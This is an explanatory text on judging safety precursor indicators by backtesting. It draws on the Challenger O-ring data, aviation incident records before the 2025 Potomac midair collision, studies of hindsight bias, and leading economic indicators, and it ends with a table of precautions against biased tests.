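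Very different curves can fit the flight data equally well. For example, a two-step model gives the O-rings one chance of damage below 65°F and another above it. Five of the 24 primary O-rings on the cold flights had damage, or 21%, against 4 of the 114 on the warm flights, or 3.5%. This model fits the data slightly better than the logistic curve does, though it has the advantage of a dividing line chosen to suit them. At 31°F it predicts damage to about one O-ring, while the logistic curve predicts five. No previous flight had been cold enough to show which prediction was right.

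The 82% figure is therefore unreliable. The case for delaying the launch still holds, because even the two-step model gives a 75% chance of damage to at least one O-ring at 31°F. That case assumes only that extra cold doesn't make the joints safer, and laboratory evidence supported this. In 1985 Thiokol squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart. The Rogers Commission reports that at 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

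### How much depends on one flight

Simonoff refitted the curve without the 75°F flight that had two damaged O-rings, and the estimate for 31°F rose from 82% to 96%. Leaving out the 53°F flight instead lowers the estimate to about 66%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 99%, and the slope is no longer statistically significant.

The two-by-two table is less sensitive to removing the coldest flight. Without it, all three remaining cold flights still had damage, compared with only 3 of the 19 warm ones, a difference that would happen by chance about 1.3% of the time. So the claim that cold flights had more damage does not depend on any single flight, unlike the steepness of the curve.

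Clerical differences in the damage counts also change the estimate at 31°F. *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* compares two published versions of the counts, one of which gives 82% and the other 99%. The version that gives 82% appears to match the original sources.

### Whether temperature was a choice made in hindsight

The choice of temperature as an indicator was only partly hindsight. In February 1985, after the 53°F flight, Thiokol told NASA that low temperature had made blow-by more likely. But the 65°F line, the regression and most of the temperatures came only after the accident. Joint temperature also has to be calculated from the preceding days' weather. The air was 64°F when the 53°F flight took off, so a thermometer at the launch pad would have given little sign of trouble.

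The shuttle flew nine more times between Thiokol's warning and the accident, and these flights provide a small test of the warning on new data. The one flight below 65°F had field-joint damage, as did one of the eight warmer flights. This agrees with the warning, but if damage were unrelated to temperature, there would still be a 22% chance that the cold flight was one of the two damaged.

The pressure used in leak checks was a rival indicator. Before each launch, technicians pumped air between the two O-rings to check for leaks. The air could blow holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings, and hot gas could then jet through. In February 1984, NASA raised the pressure for field joints to 200 pounds per square inch (psi). The Rogers Commission writes that over half of the flights after the change had field-joint damage, but its table lists damage on only 6 of 15. As an indicator, a 200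 psi leak check has a better hit rate than temperature (6 out of 7) but a much worse false alarm rate (9 out of 16).

Separating the flights by both variables helps to tell them apart:

| Field-joint leak check | Damaged flights below 65°F | Damaged flights above 65°F |
|---|---|---|
| 200 psi | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |
| 50 or 100 psi | no flights | 1 of 8 |

Cold flights had much more O-ring damage than warm flights with the same high leak-check pressure, and pressure made little visible difference among the warm flights. The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit found no significant effect of pressure on field-joint erosion once its model included temperature. It called this curious, given the evidence that high pressure made holes in the putty. But every cold flight had a 200 psi check, so the record is not enough to determine whether cold would have been as damaging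 without one.

### Choosing the comparison flights

Analysts should choose a backtest's uneventful periods by the same procedure as its eventful ones. A suitable rule is to include every shuttle launch before January 28, 1986 whose boosters were later inspected. This rule does not depend on temperature or damage, and it yields 7 flights with O-ring damage and 16 without.

The Rogers Commission reported O-ring damage on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above, but the 20 include the flight whose boosters were lost and could not be inspected. The correct figure is 3 of 19. The error is small, but an analyst who routinely treats uninspected flights as undamaged will understate how often damage occurs.

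Including ground tests would make a larger difference. The Rogers Commission lists 11 test firings of single boosters. None had field-joint damage, and 8 had joints below 65°F. Adding all 11 to the 23 flights would raise the false alarm rate from zero to 8 out of 27, or 30%, and cut precision from 100% to 33%. Robison and colleagues consider such tests relevant because firing a booster on its side strains its joints more than flight does.

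The test results are hard to reconcile with the flights, however. Eight cold tests involved 24 primary O-rings in field joints, and none was damaged. If each had the 21% chance of damage seen on cold flights, the chance of all 24 escaping damage would be about 1 in 270, or about 1 in 7,000 using the logistic curve. The joints evidently behaved differently on the test stand, perhaps because of how workers had applied the putty or checked for leaks. Combining the tests with the flights would therefore understate the danger of a cold launch.

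## Aviation precursor programs and the 2025 Potomac midair collision

Aviation has far more flights to compare than the shuttle program had before Challenger. The main US program for sharing aviation safety data can draw on radar records of more than 120 million flights, nearly all of them uneventful.

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, killing 67 people. Analysts later counted more than 15,000 earlier occasions when a helicopter and a commercial airplane had come close together near the same airport. Whether that count was a warning sign depends on what the same count would have shown at other airports.

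### What aviation records

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too early while approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. Six weeks later TWA Flight 514 hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning on to other airlines.

In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines and runs air traffic control, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with NASA. Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers can send it confidential reports. A pilot who reports a possible violation can keep flying, because the FAA gives up the right to suspend the pilot's certificate. Tamuz found that some pilots submit very brief summaries, apparently just to get this protection.

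The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has a public database, going back to 1988, that can supply a backtest with descriptions of what went wrong. It can't supply incident rates, and analysts can't use it to compare airlines because its staff remove airline names. After a crash, the staff routinely search for earlier near accidents in similar conditions. These searches can find warnings that preceded the crash, but they don't show how often similar warnings weren't followed by one.

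In one case, ASRS analysts identified a hazard early enough for it to be acted on. They noticed that skilled pilots were almost losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed following distance. According to Tamuz, the data did not reach the right people at the FAA, and the agency acted only after several accidents.

Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which pilots report to their own company. A committee of managers, union representatives and FAA staff reviews the reports and can change procedures or retrain a pilot. These reports keep the operational detail that ASRS removes, but federal rules protect them from disclosure. Controllers have a similar voluntary program, but they must report certain events, such as aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow.

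The FAA also used to publish a database of near midair collisions. It stopped adding to the database in 2021 because of a software change, so a backtest that ran past that date would show near misses disappearing.

Routine flight-data monitoring does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. Airlines download data from the recorders on their aircraft, including after uneventful flights, so an analyst can fill in all four cells of the table. But the recorders store only what the airline has set them up to store. An airliner's collision-avoidance system first gives a traffic alert. If the other aircraft keeps coming, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend. Nearly all flights in the shared data have recorders that store resolution advisories, but only about 42% have recorders that store traffic alerts. The collision-avoidance system also suppresses resolution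 advisories below 900 feet during descent to avoid nuisance warnings, so their absence near a runway is not evidence of safety.

Radar is the best source for a backtest because it covers aircraft whose owners report nothing, and an analyst can apply any threshold to the old tracks. But much of the traffic near airports relies on visual separation, in which one pilot confirms seeing another aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. On radar, a routine pass of this kind can look the same as one that surprised both crews.

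The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) combines all these sources. A contractor, the MITRE Corporation, removes identifying details and gives participants summaries. The number of participants grew from 42 in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, so a raw count of events could rise because more companies were contributing. One airline said its data took three to six months to appear. An as-of backtest, which uses only the data available at the time, would have to leave out those last months before an accident, which are often the most interesting.

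### Do airlines with more incidents have more deaths?

The National Academy of Engineering committee expected precursor data to show whether safety was improving. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang had tested a related idea in Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), which examined whether major US airlines with more nonfatal incidents and accidents also had a higher risk of passenger deaths.

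They measured risk as the chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight:

Q = V / N

N is the number of flights, and V is the sum, over all flights, of the share of passengers killed. If an airline makes 5 million flights, and all the passengers are killed on one and 20% on another, V is 1.2 and Q is about 1 in 4.2 million. Unlike a count of deaths, Q does not depend on how full the planes were.

For January 1990 to March 1996, they correlated each airline's Q with its rate of nonfatal events per 100,000 departures:

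| Events counted | Correlation with passenger death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

All four correlations are negative, so airlines with more nonfatal events tended to have slightly lower death risk. In slides from an earlier presentation, Barnett (1997) remarks that removing minor events from the count should improve the indicator but makes it worse. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled on major domestic airlines, while the death risk fell by a factor of three.

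Barnett and Wang's only explanation for the negative sign is that it is an oversimplification to think chance decides whether an event becomes a fatal accident. If crew skill also matters, for example, an airline could have many incidents but be good at stopping them from getting worse. Better reporting could explain some of the doubling over time.

But the correlations are well within the range of chance, so they may not need explaining. Only about ten US passenger airlines were large enough to count as major. With ten airlines, the 95% interval around −0.34 runs from about −0.80 to +0.37, so the data are compatible with a modest positive link.

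The death risks were also largely a matter of luck. Barnett and Wang calculate that an airline averaging one fatal accident per decade has a 37% chance of having none in a given decade. From 1987 to 1996, USAir's risk was about five times that of the other long-established national airlines, but in the previous decade it had been about a fifth of theirs. Even if all these airlines had been equally safe, there was an 11% chance that the unluckiest would look as bad as USAir did. No indicator could correlate strongly with an outcome this random. Yorio and Moore's study of mines included far more deaths.

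The study is good evidence against ranking airlines by their incident rates, but much weaker evidence that incidents give no warning. It compares incidents and deaths over the same six years, so it doesn't test whether incidents precede deaths. It also combines every kind of incident, and an indicator designed for one type of crash might do better.

Barnett and Wang also found that on routes between rich and developing countries, airlines from both groups had a death risk of about 1 in 600,000 flights. On domestic flights in rich countries, the risk was about 1 in 8 million. The dangers of the flying environment seemed to matter more than which airline was flying, which is a reason to count close calls by place.

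### The collision

Reagan National Airport is on the west bank of the Potomac River. In January 2025, a helicopter corridor called Route 4 ran along the east bank, with a published altitude of 200 feet. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter at that height over the bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach to runway 33. The gap shrank if the helicopter strayed farther over the water.

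On the night of the accident, PSA Airlines Flight 5342 was approaching runway 1 from the south when the controller asked its crew to switch to runway 33. An Army Black Hawk was flying down the river. The controller told the helicopter's crew about the jet, and they replied that they had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which the controller approved. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

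Three pilots from the Army battalion later said they had assumed that staying at or below the published altitudes kept them clear of airplanes. The FAA said it had not designed the routes to provide that separation.

### What the records contained

NTSB asked for every source that might have shown the risk of a collision between an airplane and a helicopter near the airport. The counts differ enormously:

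| Source | Period | Events | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' ASAP reports of close calls | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | 18 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports of close calls | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 | 2 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports of close calls | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | 8 |
| ASRS reports of close calls | 1988–2024 | 33 | 1 |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution advisories caused by helicopters | 2021–2024 | 78 | 20 |
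| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 4,681 |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 85 | 26 |

The investigation's best-known figure, 15,214 encounters, comes to about 13 a day, or 1.6% of the 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings in the period. This total includes the 85 much closer encounters. Pilots coincidentally also filed 85 ASAP reports. The NTSB gives the closer encounters as 0.004% of operations, but 85 out of 944,179 is 0.009%.

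Most of the 15,214 events were probably unremarkable. A nautical mile is over 6,000 feet, and helicopters on the river could hardly avoid coming within that distance of arriving jets. The 85 events are more alarming, though radar data can't show how many of those pilots had the other aircraft in sight.

There were few written reports, but they described many of the conditions of the accident. Pilots and controllers had complained about helicopters flying too high, conflicts on the approach to runway 33, and a single controller handling both helicopters and airplanes, as happened that night. In April 2024, an airline pilot reported passing about 300 feet above a helicopter that controllers had not mentioned. Judging whether such reports were unusual would require comparing them with pilots' reports from other busy airports.

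The share of helicopter traffic above the altitude limit might have been a better indicator, but how urgent the problem looks depends on how one counts. From January 2024 to the day after the accident, 17% of radar positions on the stretch of Route 4 that included the collision site were above the limit, but 260 of the 523 flights, about half, were above it at some point. CBS News analysed FAA data for the year before the collision and put the share of helicopters above the 200-foot limit at one in ten.

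The totals also don't show whether the danger was increasing. NTSB reports an average of 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet on Routes 1 and 4 between January 2018 and February 2025. CBS News counted 99 in 2024, or about 8 a month. If both used the same definition, the 2024 rate was roughly 50% above average, which might have been enough to trigger an alarm. But the comparison is unreliable because NTSB's total and average imply that the data cover only about 62 of those 86 months.

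### Why no alarm followed

Almost all the raw data existed before the accident, but nobody was tracking the number of close encounters. ASIAS produced the count of 15,214 for the NTSB in the weeks after the collision. The FAA could have counted close encounters at any time with its system for reconstructing flight paths from radar, but it mainly used the system to study efficiency. The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, and therefore no threshold for how many were too many.

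The FAA had one automatic alarm, a program called ARIA that scores encounters by how close two aircraft are, how close they are likely to get and how fast they are converging. It sends the riskiest encounters to a quality-assurance team. Between June 2022 and May 2025, a period that ends four months after the accident, ARIA sent 874 encounters around Reagan National for review. The reviewers classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period.

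According to the NTSB, the reviewers concentrated on whether anyone had broken the rules. A close pass under visual separation usually broke none. Even an indicator that crosses its threshold 874 times is no use if reviewers then discard every event that was legal. Similarly, at Davis-Besse, the ratings stayed green while the coolant leak remained within its legal limit.

ASIAS had used resolution advisories to identify some collision risk near bridges north and south of the airport. Closer to the airport, airplanes were below 900 feet, where the collision avoidance system suppresses these advisories, so a map of them would have shown little danger where the aircraft were lowest. Traffic alerts could have shown the danger there, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport were not set up to save them for monitoring. On the night of the accident, the jet's crew got a traffic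 alert about 20 seconds before impact but no resolution advisory.

The two operators had even less information. PSA required its pilots to report resolution advisories but not traffic alerts. It reviewed its own reports and the ASIAS summaries but did not identify a heightened risk of hitting a helicopter at Reagan National. The Army did not take part in ASIAS and had no program for monitoring flight data from its helicopters. Defense Department policy required such a program, but an Army safety official testified that it had never received funding. The Army's near-miss system had no reports from the area, and the brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the previous year. Military helicopters made thousands of flights a year on these routes, so the absence of reports mostly showed that pilots weren't using the system.

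Controllers at the airport had seen the danger without any of these counts. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, they formed a working group, which proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4. The group later asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying hotspots were for ground traffic. Members recalled getting little explanation of why the FAA would not move the route.

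The lead time was therefore more than a decade. FAA rules also required an annual review of each helicopter chart, but the agency could not produce any record of such reviews for the Washington area. A reviewer who compared Route 4 with the approach to runway 33 could have found the 75-foot gap without counting any incidents.

It is hard to say whether a regularly published count would have changed the FAA's mind. It would have given the controllers evidence harder to dismiss than their own judgement. But managers could have correctly pointed out that thousands of encounters had ended without a collision, much as NASA's managers had argued about foam.

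### Would the count have singled out this airport?

An FAA analyst in 2024 could not have known which airport would have the next collision, so the count would have been useful only if it put Reagan National near the top of a list short enough to act on. Neither the NTSB nor the FAA appears to have published an equivalent of the 15,214 figure for other airports. The NTSB says the lack of a standard measure makes it difficult to compare locations.

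Its one comparison between airports is discouraging. From February 2020 to February 2025, there were 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights near Reagan National, compared with a national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th out of 257. If the ranking runs from highest rate to lowest, a threshold low enough to flag Reagan National would also have flagged 113 of the 256 other airports, a false alarm rate of 44% for this one accident.

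This is partly a weakness of resolution advisories as an indicator. The figure covers conflicts with all kinds of aircraft and omits encounters at the low altitudes where the collision happened. A count of helicopters close to landing airplanes might have ranked the airport much higher. It would probably also have ranked other cities with many helicopters highly, but it is impossible to tell how many without the figures.

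The FAA came close to making this comparison after the accident. In April 2025, it published an analysis of US airports with charted helicopter routes, using radar data, collision-avoidance advisories and near-miss reports. The analysis identified hazards but left out Reagan National, which was to have a separate review. In January 2026, the FAA told NTSB that it had analyzed helicopters around the airport in depth, but it had not supplied that analysis by the time NTSB finished its report.

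The airports chosen for the review give a rough idea of how many airports would have been on a list of suspected risks. AIN's *In Wake of Crash, FAA Looking at Mixed Traffic at Multiple Airports* (2025) describes a plan to examine 10 "hot spots" immediately and then the rest of the country. The FAA's *Rotorcraft Safety Roundtable Media Readout* (2025) mentions an initial focus on Harry Reid airport in Las Vegas and adds that the agency was using machine learning to search incident reports for areas of risk. The magazine Airways reports that Burbank and Van Nuys, neighbouring airports near Los Angeles, were also under analysis.

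The FAA described its hotspots in terms of exposure, as airports with charted helicopter routes and nearby airplane traffic. It did not say that they had crossed a threshold for close encounters. Suppose a count of close encounters had flagged Reagan National and 10 other airports, and only Reagan National then had a collision. The precision would be 1 in 11, which would easily justify checking helicopter routes against approach paths at all 11 airports, but perhaps not closing 11 corridors.

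A similar problem arises within the airport's own airspace. A radar map of encounters between 2018 and early 2025 shows clusters at the accident site and to its north and south, on the approaches to other runways. Only about 7% of the airplanes landing from the south used runway 33 in the years for which the NTSB gives figures, so a raw count would give most weight to the busier approaches. The number of close encounters *per landing* on runway 33 would be a fairer measure of that approach, and the radar data needed to calculate it exist.

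A backtest using only Reagan National's records can't show whether a threshold predicts collisions. Encounters averaged 390 a month and would have exceeded any low threshold every month, including the 39 months from October 2021 to December 2024, when no collision occurred. A higher threshold might have identified the months with the most encounters, but there is only one accident to test it against.

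The FAA had no estimate of how likely each close encounter was to end in a collision, comparable to the NRC's conditional core damage probability. The 85 closest encounters occurred at a rate of about 26 a year. If 1 in 1,000 such encounters leads to a collision, the airport should expect one about every 38 years; if 1 in 100 does, it should expect one about every four years. Inspectors did rate the collision risk of reported near misses on a scale from "critical" to "unknown potential", but these labels can't be added up across thousands of radar encounters.

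### Recommendations since the accident

Soon after the collision, the FAA restricted helicopters around the airport, and in March 2025 it removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts. In its final report, the NTSB recommended that the FAA create an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of where they happen. Analysts could then test the count at every airport, including those that have had no accidents. The recommendation does not set a threshold, which the FAA would need to use the database as an alarm.

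The NTSB also asked the FAA to tell operators promptly when their aircraft are involved in a near miss or trigger a resolution advisory. Helicopter operators often did not know they had set off warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out. Prompt notice matters because the other aircraft can be hard to identify later. Analysts could confidently identify it in only 123 of the 366 resolution advisories near the airport between April 2023 and March 2025. In 56 of those 123 cases it was a helicopter, nearly always one belonging to a police or medical operator.

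Military helicopters may have been the problem more often than this suggests, because aircraft that do not broadcast their position are harder to identify afterwards, and the rules let military aircraft switch off their broadcasts on sensitive missions. Military helicopters made 79% of the helicopter flights on the nearby routes, and the Army helicopter in the collision was not broadcasting its position.

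The NTSB recommended a flight-data monitoring program for the Army, which could have revealed how often its helicopters flew above the altitude limit on Route 4. It also recommended a survey to find out why pilots weren't filing reports.

Progress has been mixed. By September, the NTSB had found 11 of the FAA's 33 responses inadequate, including one on equipment that would let pilots receive the position broadcasts of nearby aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'*). In November, a National Academies study found that hazardous gaps that had contributed to the collision persisted (Daleo, 2026, *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National*). The study called for stronger safety oversight and an assessment of how much traffic the airport can handle. It also flagged an unresolved conflict over altitude requirements on the helicopter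 routes (AIN, 2026, *Task Group*).

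## Hindsight bias and other ways a backtest flatters an indicator

Anyone who studies the helicopter records from Reagan National today knows that a collision followed. Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 psychology paper reprinted in a medical journal in 2003, measured how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement.

In the first experiment, students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group did not learn how the event ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one, so three of those groups read something false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account. For the Gurkha war, the averages were:

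| Outcome | Group told nothing | Group told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events. The group that had read about an outcome gave it a higher probability in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

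The students also rated how relevant each fact in the account was to the outcome. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated it 5.8 out of 7, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. An accident analyst makes a similar judgment when deciding which entries in a maintenance log were warnings.

In the second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In the third, students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Fischhoff concluded that people either do not notice the effect or cannot undo it. The third experiment is the closest to an accident analyst's task, which is to work out what a reading would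 have meant to staff who did not know what was coming.

### How large the effect is

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.39, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. At that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), reported a correlation of 0.17 (a d of about 0.35) and called the effect small.

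Recent attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect size (d) of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a d of 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons.

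The other failure, a 2024 work by Pinto, may well be the same study as Seda and colleagues'. Both added a test of depressive symptoms, and a sentence FORRT quotes from Pinto is almost identical to one in Seda's abstract. One or two failures do not outweigh the older research, but they are a reason not to assume that every analyst's estimate is off by ten points.

The average may not apply to accident reviews. Guilbault and colleagues found a smaller effect for real events and case histories than for trivia questions. But Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, report that the bias grows with time since the event and is stronger when the outcome has a simple causal explanation. In one experiment they describe, showing people a traffic accident as a computer animation, rather than as text with a diagram, more than doubled the bias. Accident investigators often publish animations, and watching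 one before coding the logs probably increases an analyst's bias.

### Judging the decision by its result

Knowing the outcome also affects how people rate a decision, even when they know what the odds were. Baron and Hershey demonstrated this outcome bias in 1988, and their first experiment had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people. Participants read about a man with a heart condition and an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8% of patients. Some read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed.

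Participants rated the decision to operate as better when the operation succeeded, with a d of 0.77 to 1.1, depending on whether the patient or the doctor had made the decision. Among participants who said that the outcome should not affect the rating, d was still 0.64.

Hindsight bias is a serious problem for anyone asking whether staff should have acted on an indicator. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, put a question of this kind to 76 Stanford students. In their scenario, a city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch a drawbridge through the winter. Without an operator, ice or debris might collect under the bridge and cause a flood costing $1 million, so hiring one was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

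Of the students who considered this as a planning decision, 24% wanted to hire the operator. Others heard the same evidence as jurors, after the city had not hired one and a flood had happened, and 58% of them held the city liable. Hindsight might not account for the whole difference, because a trial may encourage people to look for someone to blame. But a review after an accident is usually more like a trial than a planning meeting.

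### Warnings and instructions

In the flood experiment, the judge warned a third group that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events could have gone differently. The instruction had essentially no effect, and 56% still held the city liable.

Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that the jurors may not have followed the instruction, because nobody made them state any alternatives. In a 1988 study by Arkes and colleagues, doctors who had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias than the others, though still some. Roese and Vohs consider this approach consistently effective, but advise stopping at two or three alternatives. People who struggle to think of more may take the difficulty as a sign that the known outcome was bound to happen.

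Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not have smaller effects than studies that left it alone. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, reports promising results from an instruction for jurors, so better wording may help. Kamin and Rachlinski review attempts to reduce the bias by paying people for unbiased answers or telling them to try harder, and neither worked. An analyst should therefore write down a couple of other ways the case could have ended, but should not rely on this to remove the bias. It is safer if the people making the judgements do not know the outcome.

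### Where the accident gets into the test

The analyst's knowledge of the accident can affect every choice in a backtest, starting with the choice of indicator. Corcoran lists 18 precursors at Davis-Besse that people recognised in retrospect. He marks two of them as impossible to know directly at the time, and another is the use of an alloy also found in similar plants. The list is a useful source of ideas, but its length is weak evidence of how obvious the danger was.

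An analyst can fit the threshold to the accidents just as easily. With three accidents on record, setting the threshold just below the lowest of the three readings gives any indicator a hit rate of 100%. If the indicator is unrelated to accidents, its false alarm rate will then average 75%, which is high enough to show that it is useless. But one time in eight the rate will be under 50% by chance, and the indicator may look useful.

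The time window is less conspicuous. Take an indicator that is elevated in 20% of months at random, and three accidents that have nothing to do with it:

| An alarm counts if it came within | Chance of an alarm before one accident | Chance of an alarm before all three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20% | 0.8% |
| 3 months | 49% | 12% |
| 6 months | 74% | 40% |
| 12 months | 93% | 81% |

A longer window may be justified because some hazards develop slowly. The analyst then has to judge the quiet periods by the same window, which raises their false alarm rate from 20% for a single month to 93% for a year. A report that compares "elevated in the year before every accident" with the share of single months that were elevated uses a different window for each.

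Classifying log entries also requires judgement. In a hypothetical plant, one month's log has 20 ambiguous entries, such as "valve slow to respond", and eight or more warnings in a month count as an alarm. A coder who does not know what happened next classifies 30% of the entries, or six, as warnings. If knowing about the accident raises that share to 45%, the count rises to nine and the same log produces an alarm.

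Interviews have a similar weakness. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which people read about a romantic encounter, and some learned that it ended in rape. A week later, those readers misremembered earlier details in ways that fitted the ending.

People may also misremember *when* they became worried. Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009) had people watch or read about a sequence of events and repeatedly estimate how likely an outcome was. Afterwards, participants reproduced the ups and downs of their estimates well, but placed each rise in confidence earlier than it had happened. The sequences in one of these experiments lasted less than a minute, so the results don't show how large the shift would be over months at a refinery. Still, an analyst who takes the lead time from interviews will probably overestimate it, so dated emails and work orders are better evidence.

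### An economic index that did worse on the original data

Records corrected after an accident can mislead even a coder who knows nothing about the accident. The best-studied example is the US index of leading economic indicators, which combines series that tend to turn before the wider economy does, including share prices, housing permits and new claims for unemployment insurance. Its publishers revise the figures as more complete data arrive, and occasionally change which series it includes.

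Earlier evaluations of the composite leading index had used revised figures. Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, used the provisional and partly revised figures that forecasters had at the time, and fitted each forecast only to earlier data. They found "a substantial deterioration of forecasting performance". McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, reported that the revised index helped to predict industrial production but the version available at the time did not.

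Diebold and Rudebusch suspected that the changes in components were largely responsible, since publishers could pick series that fitted the past. When the Conference Board, a business research group, revised the list in 1996, the new version no longer gave two of the old version's false recession signals. A backtest of the new version over those years will count both periods as correct, although forecasters at the time saw false alarms.

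McGuckin and Ozyildirim, who worked for the Conference Board, disagreed about the cause. They found that publishers had changed components mostly because better data became available or a series deteriorated, though they could not rule out some fitting. When they tested the index using data as first published, it improved forecasts of a broad measure of economic activity, even with the component changes included.

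Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009) later found that the index helped forecast industrial production in real time, contrary to Diebold and Rudebusch. But for the broad measure that McGuckin and Ozyildirim had used, forecasts based only on that measure's past values were about as good as those that used the index. The index may therefore have real value, but how much depends on what is being forecast and the method used. The revised data could not have settled this, because forecasters did not have them when they made their forecasts.

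Safety records change in the same ways, as NASA's count of foam losses did after the Columbia accident. Late entries can distort a backtest as much as corrections. Suppose a pump was defective in March, an accident happened in May, and an inspector entered the defect in June. If the analyst files the defect under March, the indicator gets credit for a warning that nobody could have seen. Sorting records by date of entry prevents this if the database keeps that date and does not overwrite old values. An operator that wants to run backtests later should save a dated copy of its data every month.

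### Fifty indicators and three accidents

An analyst can do everything else correctly and still find a worthless indicator by trying enough of them. Suppose there are 50 indicators, all unrelated to accidents and to each other, and each is elevated 20% of the time. The chance that a particular one was elevated before all three of three accidents is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The chance that at least one of the 50 was is

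1 − (1 − 0.2³)⁵⁰ ≈ 33%

So there is a one-in-three chance of finding an indicator with a hit rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 20% that has no connection with accidents. The number of accidents makes a large difference:

| Accidents | Chance that at least one of the 50 was elevated before all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 87% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 5 | 1.6% |

Allowing a three-month window in which any elevated month counts raises the figure for three accidents from 33% to 99.8%.

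Fifty candidates is a realistic number, since ten data series with five possible thresholds each make 50. These candidates overlap, so the chance of a false discovery is lower than for 50 independent ones. The analyst may not remember every trial, because glancing at a chart, seeing nothing before the accident and moving on counts as one.

One remedy is to require stronger evidence in proportion to the number of indicators tried, which works only if someone kept an honest count. To keep the overall chance of a false discovery at 5%, each of 50 indicators must pass a test that chance alone would pass only 0.1% of the time. An indicator that is normally elevated 20% of the time passes if it was elevated before five out of five accidents (0.2⁵ is 0.03%), but narrowly fails with four out of four (0.16%).

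Testing the chosen indicator on accidents not used to choose it removes the need to count how many indicators were tried. An unrelated indicator has a 20% chance of being elevated before one new accident and a 4% chance of being elevated before both of two, however many candidates it was chosen from. One new accident is therefore a weak test, and two are about the least that would persuade a sceptic. Few operators have two accidents they can set aside for testing, which is another reason to use precursors such as those on the NRC's list.

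### Safeguards

The main precautions deal with different problems, and each leaves something uncorrected:

| Precaution | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the metric, threshold and window in writing before scoring | Adjusting them to fit the accidents | The person writing them may already know the accidents well |
| Coders who do not know the outcome | Reading ambiguous entries as warnings because an accident followed | Staff may have logged more when they were already worried |
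| Matched uneventful periods | Mistaking the size, age or season of a site for a warning | The periods may differ in ways nobody thought of |
| Accidents held out from tuning | Rewarding an indicator that won by luck | There may be too few to test it properly |
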